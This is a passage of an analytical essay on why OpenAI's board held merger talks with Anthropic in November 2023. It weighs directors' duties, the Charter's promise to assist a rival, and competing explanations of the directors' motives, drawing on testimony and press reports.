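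Schizer, who was Musk's witness, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the case. His criticisms of OpenAI depended on facts that Musk's lawyer, Molo, had asked him to assume, but his description of directors' duties did not. In the reported cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, attacked Schizer's lack of knowledge about AI and his inability to value OpenAI's technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to judge what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. The press did not report him saying anything about Anthropic.

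The best evidence for the second premise is the Charter's statement that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". Not for Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman making the same point more bluntly: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The board that replaced Toner and her colleagues reasoned similarly about OpenAI's legal form. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that its directors wanted whichever structure was "best for the long-term success of the mission". Changing a company's structure is a much smaller step than giving up its independence, but in both cases the company is treated as a means of achieving the mission.

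The third premise is the weakest. To accept it, the directors would have had to compare a merged company under Anthropic's leaders with OpenAI under Altman or someone else. They had little evidence for this comparison, because Anthropic was less than three years old and Toner's published praise for it concerned a single decision to delay a chatbot. There is no sign that the directors made the comparison, and they may not have had time.

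The strength of any legal objection to the merger would have depended on what happened to OpenAI's nonprofit. Not for Private Gain quotes a Delaware legal authority under which an action is beyond a charity's powers if it poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals or jeopardises its assets. The paper uses this rule to oppose a plan to move control of OpenAI to a public benefit corporation. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so if the merger had put OpenAI's technology under Anthropic's structure, the same objection would have applied, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have acted on it. The objection would have been much weaker if OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled the merged company, a point the accounts leave open.

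### How much freedom the board had

Fan and Nguyen explain that an ordinary startup's board answers to the stockholders, and that venture capital firms often hold most of the votes. Such a board would judge a merger mainly by what the stockholders would get for their shares. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards "outsized discretion" to counter the pressure for profit. It likens this discretion to the stakeholder view of companies, in which directors also consider employees, customers, the local community and the environment.

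Under the stakeholder view, OpenAI's employees had their own claim on the directors, who were putting the employees' jobs and shares at risk. Under the duty that Schizer described, the mission came first, and the directors had to care about losing staff mainly because the mission might suffer. The employees' phrase "our mission and employees" is closer to the stakeholder view, while Toner's reply is closer to the duty Schizer described.

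The board had legal discretion but little practical power. The Harvard Law Review article concludes that Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force" overrode the nonprofit board and got Altman reinstated, and suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments.

Fan and Nguyen ask whether AI companies that write public aims into their structure risk neglecting ordinary good governance. The weekend of the talks suggests that OpenAI did neglect it. Its directors had the authority to consider a merger but had made few preparations for the crisis that led to the talks. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI now has a committee that can halt the release of a model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Such a committee would help with a dangerous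 model, but it would not have helped the board find a chief executive in November 2023.

### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's Charter contains a promise that seems to fit the merger proposal closely. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". An archived copy shows that the promise was still on OpenAI's website, in the same words, in January 2023, ten months before the talks.

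Anthropic could plausibly have met the first condition. The Charter does not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", but Anthropic's founders had made safety central to their work there, and Toner had praised the company's restraint in print.

The other conditions were probably not met. No one involved is reported to have claimed that Anthropic had an even chance of building AGI by November 2025. Anthropic was also not ahead of OpenAI, whose models were at least as good. The departure of OpenAI's researchers would not have brought Anthropic any closer to AGI, though the board could perhaps have argued that it would put Anthropic ahead.

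The two-year trigger was only an example, so the directors had some room for interpretation, but a much later date looks more plausible. In an April 2026 New Yorker article, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz suggested that OpenAI had arguably reached the point for cooperation by June 2025, 19 months after the talks, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage.

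No director appears to have invoked the promise. It does not appear in Sutskever's published account of the calls, the press reports of Toner's testimony, or her explanation of her remark. The promise also would not have required a merger, since OpenAI could have assisted Anthropic by sharing research or computing power while remaining independent.

According to the New Yorker article, when OpenAI was negotiating its first Microsoft investment in 2019, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this clause at the top. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now included a provision letting Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually forced another colleague to confirm it to Altman directly.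 Altman says he does not remember this.

If that provision was still in force in 2023, Microsoft could have stopped a merger with Anthropic, and Amodei would have known it. The provision may well have been one of the practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The story also makes it more significant that Sutskever did not mention anyone bringing up the Charter clause, because Amodei was on the Anthropic call and had cared about that clause more than any other.

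The promise and the rest of the Charter remained in place after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to a later update from Not for Private Gain. The promise has since become less prominent. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is a new statement of OpenAI's aims, and Index.vn noted that it does not mention stepping aside for a rival.

### Objections to a merger

OpenAI might have lost its influence over AGI in a merger. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. Most of the people who kept it there were threatening to leave for Microsoft. Field and Lopatto reported that Nadella told the court he had wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". If OpenAI had collapsed, its research would probably have continued at a company that answers to shareholders. This is a strong reason to agree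 with Sutskever's "definitely 'No'".

It is a weaker argument against a merger, which might have kept a leading AI developer under the control of people the directors trusted, but only if enough of OpenAI's researchers stayed.

Another reply, suggested by Toner's complaint about intimidation, is that the board would have no real control over executives if it had to give way whenever they predicted disaster. This is a good defence of the board's authority, but the directors still had to judge whether the prediction was accurate, and by Monday the staff were clearly serious.

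It is less clear how much the loss of OpenAI's products would have mattered. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company needed huge computing power for commercial products, but that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". But Jackson pointed out at the trial that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked Schizer whether there was any part of the mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. Not for Private Gain argued that control of a leading AI company was worth more to the mission than any sum of money. But the nonprofit would have had neither the money nor the control if OpenAI had collapsed in 2023.

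A merger would also have concentrated power, since joining two of the leading developers would have left fewer people making the important decisions. The Charter commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman has since made opposition to concentrated power a theme of OpenAI's principles. Euronews quotes the 2026 version on resisting technology that could "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

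Supporters of a merger could answer that the Charter's promise to assist a rival already means accepting some concentration of power to avoid a race. They could add that the alternatives also concentrated power. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* argues that Microsoft expanded its control over OpenAI by securing Altman's return and a new board. If so, the directors could not have kept power dispersed by rejecting a merger with Anthropic, though that does not make a merger safe.

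In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever expressed doubts about how much the choice of leader matters. He said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that deciding between the candidates will be like "choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job, though worth trying. Someone with this view would see less to gain from replacing Altman with Amodei. But Sutskever was giving his opinion at the time of the deposition, and he did not cite it as his reason for opposing the merger in 2023.

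The most damaging objection is that the directors had not planned for any of this. People familiar with their thinking told the Journal that the staff's willingness to leave and the managers' support for Altman had surprised the directors. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Besides loyalty to the mission, directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before making a major decision.

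Schizer's testimony shows how demanding that duty can be. He criticised OpenAI over Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the 2025 restructuring because he thought the nonprofit had given up a great deal without properly assessing the value of what it got in return. By that standard, the board could not have approved a merger in a weekend, because it would first have needed to value the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and its right to profits above the cap.

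The directors can fairly reply that they never approved a merger. They discussed the idea and held a call with Anthropic, and finding out whether an option is realistic is part of making an informed decision. Their lack of planning reflects worse on how they fired Altman than on their willingness to talk to Anthropic.

### Three readings of the talks

The directors may have held the talks because of a principled view of the mission, because they were desperate, or because they preferred Anthropic. These explanations can overlap, and different directors may have had different motives.

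The principled reading is that the directors considered a merger because they thought Anthropic's leaders might do more for the mission than an independent OpenAI could. Toner's remark supports this. So does her caution before joining the board in 2021, when she asked around about whether it would have any real power over the company, according to the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. McCauley testified that she had initially been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI because it was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Both women evidently took the nonprofit's role seriously. But this evidence concerns the board's power over OpenAI, which a merger might have ended. The board also approached Nat Friedman and Alex Wang about the chief executive's job, and neither was known mainly for work on AI safety.

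The directors may have considered the merger only as a last resort. Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief executive without more support from the board, and the executives were threatening to leave. Toner described the merger as one of several "difficult options", which fits this reading well. She also told the Journal that the directors' aim in the firing was to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". People with that aim would be unlikely to plan on handing the company to a competitor a day or two later. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review also attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

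This reading has two problems. Nobody has established exactly when Murati made her reluctance clear, so the board may have contacted Anthropic while it still had a willing chief executive. The directors could also have reinstated Altman at any point, so a merger was at most a last resort for directors who did not want him back.

A preference for Anthropic would explain why Amodei seems to have been the first outsider the board approached, and why Anthropic is the only company with which it is known to have discussed a merger. Toner's link to Anthropic was also closer than Eddy's questions revealed. Kanebridge News reports that Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, had been Toner's manager at Open Philanthropy, and that Toner took over his seat on OpenAI's board. But Amodei's experience would have put him near the top of almost any list of candidates, and the board moved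 on quickly when the talks failed. And if the directors preferred Anthropic because they thought it was safer, this reading is hard to separate from the principled one.

Documents from that weekend could help to decide between the three:

| Reading | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A principled view of the mission | Messages in which directors compared the two companies' approaches to AGI or discussed the Charter | Willingness to accept terms that left the nonprofit powerless, with no discussion of the mission |
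| A last resort | Proof that the board contacted Anthropic only after Murati refused to stay | Contact about a merger while Murati was still willing to do the job |
| A preference for Anthropic | Merger discussions before 17 November, or attempts to revive the idea after Anthropic raised obstacles | Equally serious merger talks with another company |

The evidence so far best fits the view that the directors considered a merger as a last resort, because the talks were brief and took place during a search for a chief executive. But the vacancy does not fully explain why they would consider putting OpenAI under a smaller competitor's leaders. Their duty to a mission rather than to shareholders also helps explain it, as does the fact that at least Toner did not think the mission depended on OpenAI's survival.

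A director could hold this view of the mission without supporting a merger. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman and told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, Reuters reported. He could imagine circumstances in which the mission would justify losing the company, but he still did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic.
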